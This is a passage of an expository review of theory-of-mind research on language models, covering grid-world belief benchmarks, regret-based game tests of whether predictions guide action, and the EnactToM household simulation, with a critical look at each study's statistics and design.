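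In one sample prompt, the agent stands at column 2, row 2, facing left. A key is in the cell directly below it, and a box is at column 4, row 4. The agent turns left twice, so that it faces right, goes forward two cells and turns right. It is now two cells above the box and facing it. The model has to predict the agent's next action, and the correct answer is "forward".

In the ball example, the log records Red's and Green's moves, and the prompt must also include the rule that agents can see into other rooms only through open doors. Ma and colleagues then gave the model two maps, one with the ball in its original room and one with the ball in its actual location, and asked which the agent was more likely to believe.

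The pilot had ten tasks with 100 questions each.

| Task | What happens | What the model has to say |
|---|---|---|
| Reality check | An agent moves around among several objects | Which of two objects it ends up closer to |
| Short-term intention | An agent heads for one of two objects | Its next move |
| Long-term intention | An agent fetches a key, goes through a locked door and walks to an object | Which of these three stages it has reached |
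| Desire | An agent collects three objects, choosing from two kinds | Which kind it prefers, if either |
| Percepts | An agent looks for a goal in another room | Whether it can see three cells ahead or without limit |
| First-order belief | Green moves the ball while Red's door is shut | Which map Red believes |
| Second-order belief | Red finds the ball without Green knowing | Which map Green thinks Red believes |
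| Non-literal communication | An agent claims to have visited an object | Whether the claim is true |
| Knowledge | An agent collects two objects and knows in advance where one of them is | Whether it knew where a particular object was |
| Emotion | One agent pushes another into a lake, and sometimes a third pulls the victim out | How an onlooker feels about the pusher or the rescuer |

Ma and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the question alone (zero-shot), with one solved example first (one-shot), and with an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4 did best on long-term intention, scoring 91 percent zero-shot and 96 percent one-shot. It was weak at recognising preferences, limits on what an agent could see, gaps in an agent's knowledge, and second-order beliefs. Neither the solved example nor step-by-step reasoning helped consistently. Some combinations have no score because the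 prompt was too long for the model.

On the reality check, GPT-4 scored 83 percent zero-shot and 95 percent one-shot. GPT-3.5 reached 78 percent with step-by-step reasoning. With 100 questions per task, the gap between 91 and 96 percent on long-term intention could easily be due to chance, while the gap between 83 and 95 percent on the reality check probably isn't.

The reality check matters because a model can also fail a belief question by losing track of the scene. GPT-4 scored 83 percent, but the check had only two options. If GPT-4 guessed whenever it lost track, it followed the scene correctly about 66 percent of the time and got half of the remaining 34 percent right by luck. The reality check is also easier than the belief tasks, since it involves only one agent and a short walk, while the belief tasks involve two agents, several doors and a ball that one of them carries. A good score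 on the reality check therefore doesn't rule out tracking errors in the belief tasks.

Ma and colleagues present the pilot as a proof of concept. It shows that researchers can write a grid-world task for every category in the ATOMS scheme, but it keeps the main limits of a story test. The question directs the model to Red's belief, and the model only observes and receives the scene as text. With two or three answer options, the model can also often be right by guessing.

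Some of the right answers are also debatable. In the knowledge task, an agent that doesn't know where an object is may happen to try the right room first, and its path then looks the same as that of an agent that knew. The percepts task has the same problem, since an agent with poor sight can choose a good route by luck. This may explain some of GPT-4's trouble with those tasks.

### Groups that talk

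*ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) then added pictures and more agents. It places three or four agents on a grid and lets them exchange information. Each agent starts out knowing some of four facts and can hear only nearby agents. All the agents know which facts the others started with. The 6,000 questions come in sets of three, about what an agent perceives, believes and will do.

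Suppose four cooks each know some of the ingredients of a dish. Ada knows about the bread and the salad, and Ben, standing next to her, says "tomato". Across the room, Cleo knows about the bread, tomato and meat, and Dan about the bread and meat. Ada wants to learn what she doesn't know and to pass on what she does. Whom will she approach? For each cook, one adds the number of things Ada can learn from that cook to the number she can teach:

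- Cleo: 1 to learn (meat) + 1 to teach (salad) = 2
- Dan: 1 to learn (meat) + 2 to teach (salad, tomato) = 3

Ada should go to Dan. If she had been too far away to hear Ben, the totals would be 3 for Cleo and 2 for Dan, and she should go to Cleo. A model that gets her perception wrong will therefore tend to get her intention wrong too.

In other tasks, an agent wants to keep information from everybody, or to help a friend without helping a rival. In the second case, the agent has to remember that the friend may pass the information on, so the safe choice is to tell the friend something the rival already knows.

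Bortoletto and colleagues count a set only if the model gets all three answers right. The averages below are over the five tasks.

| All three answers right (%) | Grid as text | Grid as image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 41.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.5 | 13.1 |
| o4-mini | not tested | 19.3 |
| People | not tested | 80.3 |

The larger models did far worse with an image than with a grid made of characters. Most of the drop came from the perception questions. In the task from the cook example, GPT-4o's score on them fell from 98 percent with text to 14 percent with an image. These were yes-or-no questions, so a model that couldn't see the grid should have scored about 50 percent by guessing.

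Scores this far below chance point to a systematic error. In all five tasks, the agents in the perception question are close enough to hear each other, so a model that always assumed they were too far apart would score zero. The benchmark has no matching scenes with the agents out of earshot. Even a high score therefore wouldn't prove that a model had used the agents' positions, because always assuming they could hear each other would score 100 percent. The wording may also have caused errors, since one version of the question requires the model to judge whether a negated statement is false.

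It is also doubtful that models reason from perception to belief to intention, as the scoring implies they do. When given the same task as an image, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 91 percent of the belief questions correctly but only 16.5 percent of the perception questions. It usually recognised that the agent had the new information but was wrong about whether she could have heard it. In three of the other tasks, the belief question can be answered from the list of what everyone knew at the start. On those tasks, o4-mini scored 100 percent on belief and about a third on perception. The combined score makes these models look worse at reasoning about minds than their scores on the separate questions do.

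In one task that was hard for a better reason, two agents exchange information while a third watches from too far away to hear them. The third agent should conclude that both now know everything, because each had what the other lacked and both wanted to share. People answered this belief question correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for o4-mini. Bortoletto and colleagues read through one Llama model's answers and found that it mostly failed to account for the agents knowing what each other knew at the start.

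The newest models in the study, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from the first half of 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The Gemini 2.5 Flash scores are also doubtful as a measure of that model's reasoning. When given text, it answered 7 percent of the belief questions correctly on a task where the older Gemini 1.5 Flash got 100 percent, which looks more like an answer-formatting problem than a failure to reason.

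### The open door

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents GridToM, which has the matching scenes that ToM-SSI lacks. It consists of 1,296 short videos with written descriptions, set on maps with three rooms and two agents. In a typical video, Yellow sees White go into the red room. Yellow then enters the green room, and White moves to the purple one. Every story has two versions that differ only in whether Yellow leaves the door open. If the door is open, Yellow sees White move and knows that White is in the purple room. If it is closed, Yellow still thinks White is in the red room.

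| First-order questions right (%) | Door open | Door closed | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, video and text | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o, video and text | 6.2 | 100 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 14.2 | 100 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o, video only | 69.6 | 30.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro, video and text | 16.8 | 100 | 16.8 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro, text only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, text only | 0 | 100 | 0 |

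GPT-4o would have had a perfect score if the test had included only false-belief stories. But the open-door versions show that it nearly always named the first room, whatever Yellow had seen. Poor visual perception can't explain this, because the written description states that Yellow can see everything outside the room when the door is open. Li and colleagues think the models had learned the pattern of false-belief tasks too well and applied it where it didn't belong. In 2026, de Haan and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in newer models, which predicted a false belief even when the object was in plain view.

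With video alone, GPT-4o's two scores add up to exactly 100 percent, as they would if it ignored the door and gave the same answer to both versions, since one of those answers must be right. The scores can therefore suggest a modest ability to follow the scene even if the model ignores the door. The share of pairs it got entirely right implies that it gave the same answer to both versions about 89 percent of the time. People also found the videos harder without text, and their score on the open-door version fell to 84.6 percent. Some doubted that an agent could see so much through a doorway.

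Li and colleagues included their own reality check, asking how many agents there were, what colour they were and which rooms they entered. GPT-4o got 76 percent of these questions right and people got 99.9 percent. So GPT-4o made more mistakes about what had happened in the scene than about what Yellow falsely believed, which is another sign that its perfect closed-door score didn't come from following events.

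Doubao's text model succeeded at the first-order task, which shows that language models at the time could do it. Second-order questions were harder. The same model got both versions right for 51 percent of the stories, and GPT-4o did so for 40 percent with text and 5 percent with video and text.

Li and colleagues also examined the internals of two smaller models, much as Aru and colleagues had recommended. They trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head, a component that determines which parts of the input influence one another. Many classifiers could detect whether a statement matched what the character believed. The researchers then shifted the output of the most informative heads in the "correct belief" direction while the model was answering. For Qwen2-VL-7B, this raised the open-door score from 27 to 60 percent and left the closed-door score at 97 percent. The share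 of stories with both versions right rose from 24 to 31 percent for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 1 to 22 percent for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The intervention clearly changed the answers, but it is weak evidence that either model came to use what the character could see.

Results also depend on the observer's viewpoint. *SoMi-ToM* (Fan et al.) tested vision-language models on richer scenes than a grid. The models scored 26.4 percentage points below people on video of the whole scene from outside, and 40.1 points below on still images from a participant's viewpoint. The two tests used different material, so viewpoint may not be the only cause of the difference, but an agent that has to act in a scene will usually have only a participant's view.

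## Measuring whether a prediction about a partner guides action

A participant's move may not fit what it predicts about its partner. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they never check whether a participant's moves fit its predictions.

The argument starts from how psychologists test people. A psychologist who asks a child where Sally will look for her marble assumes that the child would also use the answer, for instance to get to the marble first. This assumption is usually safe with people, but language models can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer, so a model's predictions and actions may come from unrelated processes. If they do, a high prediction score would be weak evidence of how the model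 will treat a partner.

### Literal loss and functional regret

Riemer and colleagues therefore score a model twice. The score for literal theory of mind is a loss that compares the partner's actual moves with the predicted ones:

*L* = *D*(*φ*(*a*), *φ*(*â*))

Here *a* is the list of moves the partner made over *T* steps, and *â* is the list the model predicted. The function *φ* turns moves into whatever the test is about, such as goals or beliefs, and *D* measures how far apart the two results are. In the experiments, *φ* leaves the moves unchanged and *D* is the percentage of wrong predictions.

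The score for functional theory of mind is regret:

Regret = Σ [*r*\*(*t*) − *r*(*t*)], summed over steps *t* = 1 to *T*

The agent's reward at step *t* is *r*(*t*), and *r*\*(*t*) is the reward that the best strategy against this particular partner would have earned. Regret is the total reward the agent lost by not playing that strategy, so a perfect score is zero. Dividing regret by *T* gives the regret per step. If nobody knows the best strategy, as may happen in complex games, researchers can compare total rewards instead.

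A third number, which connects the two scores, is the regret the model would have had if it had always played the best response to its own predictions.

### A hundred rounds against Rock

If a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, an agent that always plays Paper earns 1 point per round against a partner who always plays Rock. An agent that plays all three moves equally often wins, ties and loses a third of the rounds each, so it averages 0. That is 1 point per round less than always playing Paper, so its regret is 1.0 per round. The even mix is the game's Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can exploit it. But an agent that still plays it after seeing Rock ninety times has not used what it saw to choose its moves.

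In the experiment, each model played 100 rounds against a partner that kept repeating one move. The prompt contained the payoffs and the history of the game.

| | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per step if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
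| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Llama-2 70B got 3.2 percent of its predictions wrong. The best response to a wrong prediction ties or loses, which scores 1 or 2 points less than a win, or 1.5 less on average. Wrong predictions therefore account for 0.048 points of regret per step (3.2 percent of 1.5). The other 0.923 points came from moves that did not follow from the predictions. The tabular learner, a simple program that keeps a table of how well each move has scored, had to discover the payoffs by trial and error and still lost only about eight points in 100 rounds.

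The contrast is partly a product of the prompts. The researchers asked a question to get a move, but to get a prediction they had the model complete a sentence of the form "you chose Option J and the other player chose Option". That sentence followed a history full of nearly identical ones, so the model could have predicted well by copying the last one. When Mixtral had to predict by answering a question too, its accuracy fell from 96.7 to 59.6 percent. Acting on those predictions would have lost it 0.606 points per step, much closer to the 0.881 it actually lost in that format. With step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were no better than chance, yet it played better than it would have by acting on them. There is a gap between prediction and action in these models, but its size and even its direction depend on how the researchers prompt them.

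### Other games and attempted remedies

Riemer and colleagues repeated the test with two other games. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives the agent 10 points and the partner 7, and the other gives the agent 7 and the partner 10. The agent's best response is to match the partner, even on the option that gives the agent less. Mixtral correctly predicted 97.3 percent of its partner's moves but still lost 2.055 points per step. It would have lost 0.216 points per step if it had acted on its predictions.

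In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 8 points each and two defectors get 5. A lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. Against a partner that never changes its move, defection always scores more (10 instead of 8, or 5 instead of 0), so an agent could reach zero regret by always defecting, without observing its partner at all. Mixtral's regret of 0.949 in this game therefore measures how often it cooperated, not how well it adapted. This version of the game also scores zero on Riemer and colleagues' own measure of a good test, which is how much an agent would lose by using the best response to one partner against a different partner. Rock-paper-scissors with fixed partners scores 1.0 per step.

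They then tried to close the gap with better prompts, mainly on Llama-3 70B.

| Regret per step, Llama-3 70B | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.444 | 1.391 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.213 | 2.475 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with three worked examples | 0.121 | 0.526 |
| Model's own prediction added to the prompt | 0.256 | 1.613 |
| Partner's actual next move added to the prompt | 0.238 | 1.343 |
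| The same, with a reminder to maximise reward | 0.153 | 0.785 |
| Tabular learner, for comparison | 0.083 | 0.211 |

Reasoning helped in one game and hurt in the other. Llama-3 did worse than the tabular learner even when the prompt stated what the partner was about to play.

A reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, showed the opposite pattern. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors was only 0.074, slightly lower than the tabular learner's. But it predicted 63.7 percent of its partner's moves, and acting on those predictions would have led to a regret of 0.544 per step.

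An agent can play well against a partner with only one move without predicting what that partner will do. An agent that picks moves at random until one wins, then repeats that move forever, fails to win two rounds on average before it settles. At 1.5 points each, those rounds lose it about 3 points in 100 rounds, or 0.03 per step. That is a smaller loss than any entry in the tables, and the agent has no representation of its partner. The same rule fails against a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the winning move, so the agent ties every later round and loses 1.0 per step. The DeepSeek model lost 0.906 against tit-for-tat, while the tabular learner lost 0.224. This doesn't prove that the model was repeating whatever had won, but low regret against a partner with one move cannot rule it out.

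### Exploration, planning or understanding

An agent can also earn little for reasons unrelated to its understanding of the partner. It may not have explored enough to find out how the partner behaves, or it may plan badly.

Exploration can't explain the rock-paper-scissors result. The prompt includes the payoffs, and the history shows the partner's move whatever the agent plays, so a few rounds are enough to see the pattern. The agent also doesn't need to plan, because its move has no effect on later rounds. The runs that supplied the partner's next move removed the need for prediction too, like a full-information baseline. The agent only had to look up which move beats a named one, and Llama-3 often failed to do that. Removing the payoff table from the prompt lowered Llama-3's regret in rock-paper-scissors from 0.153 to 0.103.

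This answers the objection as stated but raises another. An agent may understand its partner and still incur regret because it failed to read a payoff table in a long prompt. Regret shows that something went wrong between observation and action, but finding out what requires further tests.

Exploration matters more when the partner reacts. A player using the "grim" strategy cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. Before that happens, its record looks the same as that of a player who always cooperates, so an agent that has only cooperated cannot know which of them it faces. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) followed a model's belief about its opponent in its written reasoning. The model's actions matched its belief in most games, but not in the early rounds against grim players, when it had not yet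 tried anything that would distinguish them from players who always cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, the model acted on its belief, but that belief was wrong at the end of almost half the rounds. When the belief was right, the model learned to cooperate.

### Newer models

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines where more recent models fail. The models played games with two actions, A and B, and random payoffs against an opponent that chose A with a fixed probability. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity, then calculated the best response to that strategy. For Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B, this response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games.

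This figure counts gains of any size, so Llama 3.1's own play is a better guide to the scale of the problem. It covered only 34.4 percent of the distance from random to optimal, partly because the model favored whichever action was labeled A, a bias unrelated to its opponents. The models also had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

GPT-5.4 mini did much better. In games with two actions, playing the best response to its stated belief would have improved its payoff in only 8.5 percent of trials. With three actions, the share rose to 28.1 percent. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, mostly lacked the letter bias, but Sobotka and colleagues report the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini.

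Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used opponents that learn. In their version of hide-and-seek, both players pick one of two options at the same time. The seeker wins if their choices match, and otherwise the hider wins. The simplest of the theory-of-mind opponents estimates how often the model picks each option. A more sophisticated one assumes that the model is making such estimates too, and each higher level adds another layer of this reasoning. Because the opponents are programs, the researchers can look up exactly what each one predicts the model will do.

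When GPT-5.4 had to estimate the opponent's expectation itself, its choices matched the best response in 66.7 percent of 54 recorded decisions, where guessing would give about half. Agreement rose to 96.3 percent when the researchers supplied the correct expectation. In a separate test, GPT-5.4's reports of what the opponent expected were less accurate than always answering 50 percent. GPT-5.4 could therefore use the expectation when given it, but had difficulty working it out from the history. Llama-2 had shown the reverse, although against a far simpler partner.

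Reward was also a poor measure of understanding here. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on good moves raised its winnings, but its forecasts of the opponent stayed worse than the constant answer. With two options, a player only needs to know which one is more likely, so a very inaccurate forecast can still lead to the right move. Xie and colleagues conclude that better play is evidence of adaptation but not, by itself, of theory of mind.

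None of these studies repeats the hundred rounds of Rock on the leading models of late 2026. Their results suggest that strong models now pass the simplest version of the test, which only requires acting on an obvious pattern. The results give much less reason to be confident that models do well with partners who adapt.

### How much is broken

Riemer and colleagues accept that AI agents in a closed system of ideal agents should play equilibrium strategies rather than tailor their play to a partner. But they point out that language models mostly deal with people and imperfect programs, where these safe strategies give up rewards that both sides might want. They also concede that people will not want a machine to adapt to them to exploit them, and treat that as a further reason to measure the ability to adapt.

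Another reply is that fine-tuning would easily solve these small games. Riemer and colleagues agree, but note that companies generally do not retrain a model for each user, so the model has to adapt from the conversation alone. They also grant that literal theory of mind may be enough when a person only wants insight from a model and will make the decision themselves.

That last concession weakens their case for the word "broken". A story test can be a sound measure of prediction, but it is a mistake to treat its score as a forecast of how the model will behave with a partner. The DeepSeek result shows that this forecast can be wrong in either direction.

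### Choices in stories, conversations and word games

Matrix games leave out most of the complexity of social life. Other researchers have looked for the same gap in richer settings. EnactToM, a household simulation, compares belief reports with task success.

*How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Thinking for Doing, an early test of whether models act on their predictions about others. It uses the moved-object stories in ToMi. In one story, Owen leaves a suit in the cupboard and Nathan later moves it to a basket. Both plan to use the suit soon. The original question is where Owen will look for the suit, and the new one is which character the model would help by saying where it is. GPT-4 scored 93 percent on the original questions and 50 percent on the new ones, where guessing would give 26 percent. People overwhelmingly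 chose the character with the false belief.

GPT-4 did far better when the prompt either hinted that the information was about an object's location or stated where Owen would look. It mainly had trouble identifying Owen's belief as relevant without such help. Prompting it to imagine what might happen next and then consider which action would help raised its score to 71 percent. Part of the original gap may also come from ToMi being too easy, since Zhong and colleagues later found that simple rules can answer most of its questions.

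*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories with three questions each. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. The best models, including GPT-5, scored over 95 percent on questions about what a character knows. Most of the larger models did at least 30 percent worse at predicting what the character will do, though o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 84.1 percent.

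Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.2 percent on questions about what characters know, 23.6 percent on what they will do, and 16.7 percent on whether their actions were reasonable. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so the model was systematically choosing the action of someone who knew the hidden fact, possibly because a detail like moldy chips usually matters later in a story, which makes it seem likely that the character will discover it.

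By the definitions above, all three questions test literal theory of mind, because the model only predicts or judges what somebody else does. SimpleToM thus shows an inconsistency between two kinds of prediction. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) also tests only literal theory of mind, although it calls its second task functional. It uses real conversations from counseling, emotional support and persuasion. In the first task, a model reads part of a conversation and infers a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge or trust. Most models scored 80 percent or more. In the second, the model is given only a description of these mental states and has to choose which of four continuations follows. Most scored near or below the 25 percent expected from guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83 percent.

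Yadav and colleagues withheld the conversation so that models could not pick the continuation with the most similar topic. A domain expert answered all 20 sampled questions correctly, so the task is possible. But it is unusual, because people normally hear what someone said before responding. Models also improved steadily as the researchers restored the conversation. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would respond well in an actual exchange. Standard models also had to answer immediately, while reasoning models such as Gemini 3 Pro could think first.

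Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, come closer to functional theory of mind, because success depends on what a partner does. Their game relies on Schelling points, options that people tend to converge on without communicating because they stand out. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and have to pick the same word. Suppose one is a chef and the other a surgeon, and the words are "saucepan", "scalpel", "knife" and "house". The best choice depends on who knows what:

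- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "knife", which relates to both.
- If only the chef knows the other's profession, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no way of guessing "saucepan", and the chef has to allow for that.
- If neither knows, both should choose "house", the common word that has nothing to do with either profession.

The game lasts one move and gives the players nothing to explore, so it largely avoids the objection about exploration and planning. Of the 14 models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to 100 percent in the first two conditions. When only one player knew, most other models reached the expected word in about 20 to 30 percent of games. They usually failed because the informed player ignored the fact that the other didn't know. When neither knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. In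 failed games, the models often confused private knowledge with knowledge both players had in their written reasoning.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage, however, because it generated the scenarios and so chose the words that were supposed to stand out. It also judged the models' reasoning. Both players in a pair are the same model, so they can sometimes agree just by having the same tendencies, which would not help either of them with an unfamiliar partner.

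## Household simulations where success depends on who knows what

In a household task, one agent may know where an object belongs while only another can enter that room, so both fail unless somebody passes the information on. Matrix games differ in that both players see the same payoffs and history. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around such differences in information. Teams of AI agents, nearly always with two or three members, have to put objects in place and open or close furniture in a simulated 3D house. The researchers score both what the agents do and what they can report about one another's knowledge.

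In one task, a picture frame has to end up on a particular kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knows that it is cabinet 43 but cannot enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is on a stool in the closet but cannot enter the closet. Agent 2 can enter both but knows neither fact. Messages are scarce, so Agent 0 should send the cabinet number at once. In the run that Juneja and colleagues describe, Agent 0 spent 15 turns on other chores. Agent 1 guessed cabinet 40, and Agent 2 put the frame there. Agent 0 sent the right number only when the episode was nearly over.

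Every task limits the number of messages and closes some rooms to some agents. In 57 percent of tasks, only certain pairs of agents can message each other, so some agents may need another agent to relay a fact. In 16 percent, an object in one room controls something in another, so the agent using it cannot see the effect. Half the tasks are cooperative, and the other half are "mixed-motive", meaning that agents also have private goals.

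### The knowledge operator

Juneja and colleagues write each goal in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and add an operator *K* for knowledge. *K*₁(*φ*) means that Agent 1 knows the fact *φ*, and it becomes true when Agent 1 sees *φ* or receives a message about it. Operators can nest, so *K*₀(*K*₁(*φ*)) means that Agent 0 knows that Agent 1 knows *φ*.

Suppose the goal is that a bowl is on a table, that Agent 0 knows that Agent 1 knows this, and that a cabinet is open. Ordinary planning programs cannot handle nested knowledge, so the researchers' compiler turns each piece of knowledge into a simple marker that is on or off. It also creates actions that switch the markers on: "observe", for an agent in the right room, and "inform", which uses up a message. A planning program then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal:

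1. Agent 1 puts the bowl on the table.
2. Agent 1 sees it there, so *K*₁(*φ*) is true.
3. Agent 1 uses a message to tell Agent 0 where the bowl is, so *K*₀(*φ*) is true.
4. Agent 1 uses its other message to tell Agent 0 that it knows this, so *K*₀(*K*₁(*φ*)) is true.
5. The other agent opens the cabinet.

If the program finds such a plan, the task has a solution. People would not need step 4, because when someone tells you where the bowl is, you can normally infer that they know where it is.

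A goal's depth is its number of nested operators. The outermost operator represents an agent's own knowledge, so a depth-2 goal requires first-order reasoning about another agent, and a depth-3 goal requires second-order reasoning. EnactToM has 112 tasks of depth 1, 79 of depth 2 and 109 of depth 3.

However, the *K* part of the goal does not affect whether a team succeeds. A team solves the example task if the bowl is on the table and the cabinet is open at the end, regardless of what any agent knows. The *K* part supplies the probes that agents answer after the episode. In one probe, an agent predicts what Agent 2 would report about whether a certain cabinet is open.

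### Building and checking the tasks

A language model working as a coding agent writes the tasks. It receives a category and a depth, loads a house, and reads some existing tasks as examples. It then writes the formal goal before the shared description and each agent's private facts. When it wrote the description first, it invented requirements that no program could check, such as agents feeling satisfied with the arrangement.

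Each draft must then pass several checks. A program confirms that the objects exist and that the goal has the requested depth. Two language models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2, separately rate the draft on eight criteria, including whether every agent is needed and whether the private facts give away how to coordinate. The last criterion matters because in early versions, an agent's instructions might tell it to ask Agent 1 to open the fridge and then tell Agent 2 the result, and agents simply obeyed. Relaxing this criterion raised the average pass rate from 26.7 to 43.5 percent.

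The last step is a full-information baseline, in which the agents attempt the task with all private facts shared among them. If the agents fail, the researchers discard the task. Without this step, 51 percent of the generated tasks were physically unsolvable even with full information. A benchmark that skipped it would have counted every failure on those tasks as a failure of theory of mind.

Juneja and colleagues conclude that, with the baseline in place, "scores reflect ToM", which slightly overstates what the baseline shows. It shows that some model managed the task with full information, but not that each evaluated model could do so reliably. A team that occasionally drops a step could pass the baseline once and later fail because it dropped a step, rather than because it reasoned poorly about mental states. The paper does not report full-information scores for the evaluated models, and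 these would be the obvious addition.

The researchers also checked the depth labels by hand on 50 tasks and found 49 valid, meaning that the outermost agent could not see the fact for itself and had to rely on communication. In 33 of the 49, the information had to pass through an intermediary, while in the other 16 one direct message was enough. This confirms that the *K* goals are not trivial, but it does not show that agents need reasoning of the labelled depth to complete the physical goals, which are the only ones that count towards success.

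### What the seven models scored

The benchmark has a standard split and a hard split, which differ in the examples given to the coding agent. Frontier models had failed 80 percent of these examples for the standard split and 90 percent for the hard split. Each model attempted each task three times.

| Average over three runs (%) | Standard: tasks solved | Standard: probes | Hard: tasks solved | Hard: probes |
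|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

The last three models have some missing runs, which the researchers counted as failures.

Juneja and colleagues put most weight on a stricter measure, which counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds in all three runs. They argue that one success in three is luck. By this measure, Gemini-Flash solved 22.5 percent of tasks on the standard split, Gemini-Pro 12.5 percent, GPT-5.4 5 percent and the others none. On the hard split, all seven models scored zero, although they averaged 45.0 percent on the probes. Their main conclusion is that models can often state what their partners know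 but cannot reliably use that knowledge.

The zero adds little to the single-run scores. Gemini-Pro solved hard tasks 6.7 percent of the time, so if attempts are independent and the tasks are equally hard, it would solve a given task three times in a row about 0.03 percent of the time (0.067³). If a few tasks were much easier than the rest, streaks would be more common. This happened on the standard split, where Gemini-Flash's average alone would predict a rate of about 8 percent, but the actual rate was 22.5 percent. The hard split shows no sign of such easy tasks. The published percentages correspond to 44 successes across all the models, and a model solved the same task twice in only two cases. Seven zeros are to be expected when successes are that rare and scattered.

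The gap between solving tasks and answering probes also depends on the split. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro and Gemini-Flash did better at solving tasks than at answering probes, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. Averaged over the seven models, the two scores are almost the same, at about 19 percent. On the hard tasks, a gap opens because task scores fell and every model's probe score rose. DeepSeek's probe score rose from 0 to 36.7 percent and Kimi's from 5 to 44.2 percent. Generating harder tasks should not make models better at reporting what their partners know, so the hard split's probes were probably easier. Juneja and colleagues do not explain the rise.

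Even a stable gap would be hard to interpret. To solve a task, several agents must take many correct steps, while a probe requires only one answer. The probes also come at the end of the episode, after the messages have arrived, so an agent can answer correctly about something it learned too late to use. The published results do not show whether teams that answered the probes correctly were also more likely to solve the task, which would be more informative than the gap.

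### How many tasks, and how they were chosen

Juneja and colleagues describe each split as containing 150 tasks. Their printed standard errors imply a much smaller test. For Gemini-Pro's 39.2 percent on the standard split, 150 tasks with three runs each would give

√(0.392 × 0.608 / 450) = 2.3 percentage points,

but the table gives 4.5 points, which fits 120 runs, or 40 tasks. The scores that count whole tasks are also all multiples of 2.5 percent, or one task in 40, and the separate scores for the two categories fit 22 cooperative and 18 mixed-motive tasks. The table's caption refers to "matched standard and hard subsets", so the researchers probably ran a sample of each split. Neither the dataset statistics nor the appendices give its size.

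With 40 tasks, Gemini-Pro's 12-point advantage for acting on the standard split could be due to chance, and Gemini-Flash's 15-point advantage is only somewhat stronger evidence. The gaps on the hard split are far too large to be due to chance, so the small sample matters less for the headline result than how the tasks were selected.

Scores on the hard split are low partly because of how its tasks were selected. The generation process uses failed tasks as examples. It also normally runs a target model on each new task and keeps the task only if the model fails with partial information and succeeds with full information. A score near zero on these tasks is therefore not a measure of how often the same models would fail on household tasks chosen another way. It counts in the benchmark's favor that the tasks were also hard for models that had no part in the selection. The targets were GPT-5.4,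 DeepSeek-v3.2 and a version of Claude Sonnet, yet the two Gemini models fell furthest, from around 40 percent to 4 and 7 percent.

### Why the teams failed

The researchers read 40 failures and attributed 37 to breakdowns in coordination over knowledge. In seven, an agent held back a fact that a partner needed, as in the task with the picture frame. In eight, an agent did something and never told the teammate who needed to know. In four, agents wasted scarce messages. One agent twice tried to reach a partner it had no permission to message, and between the two attempts used its only successful message on something less important. The remaining 18 involved private goals or requests that a partner could not carry out, such as a request to put a bowl down in a kitchen the partner could not enter.

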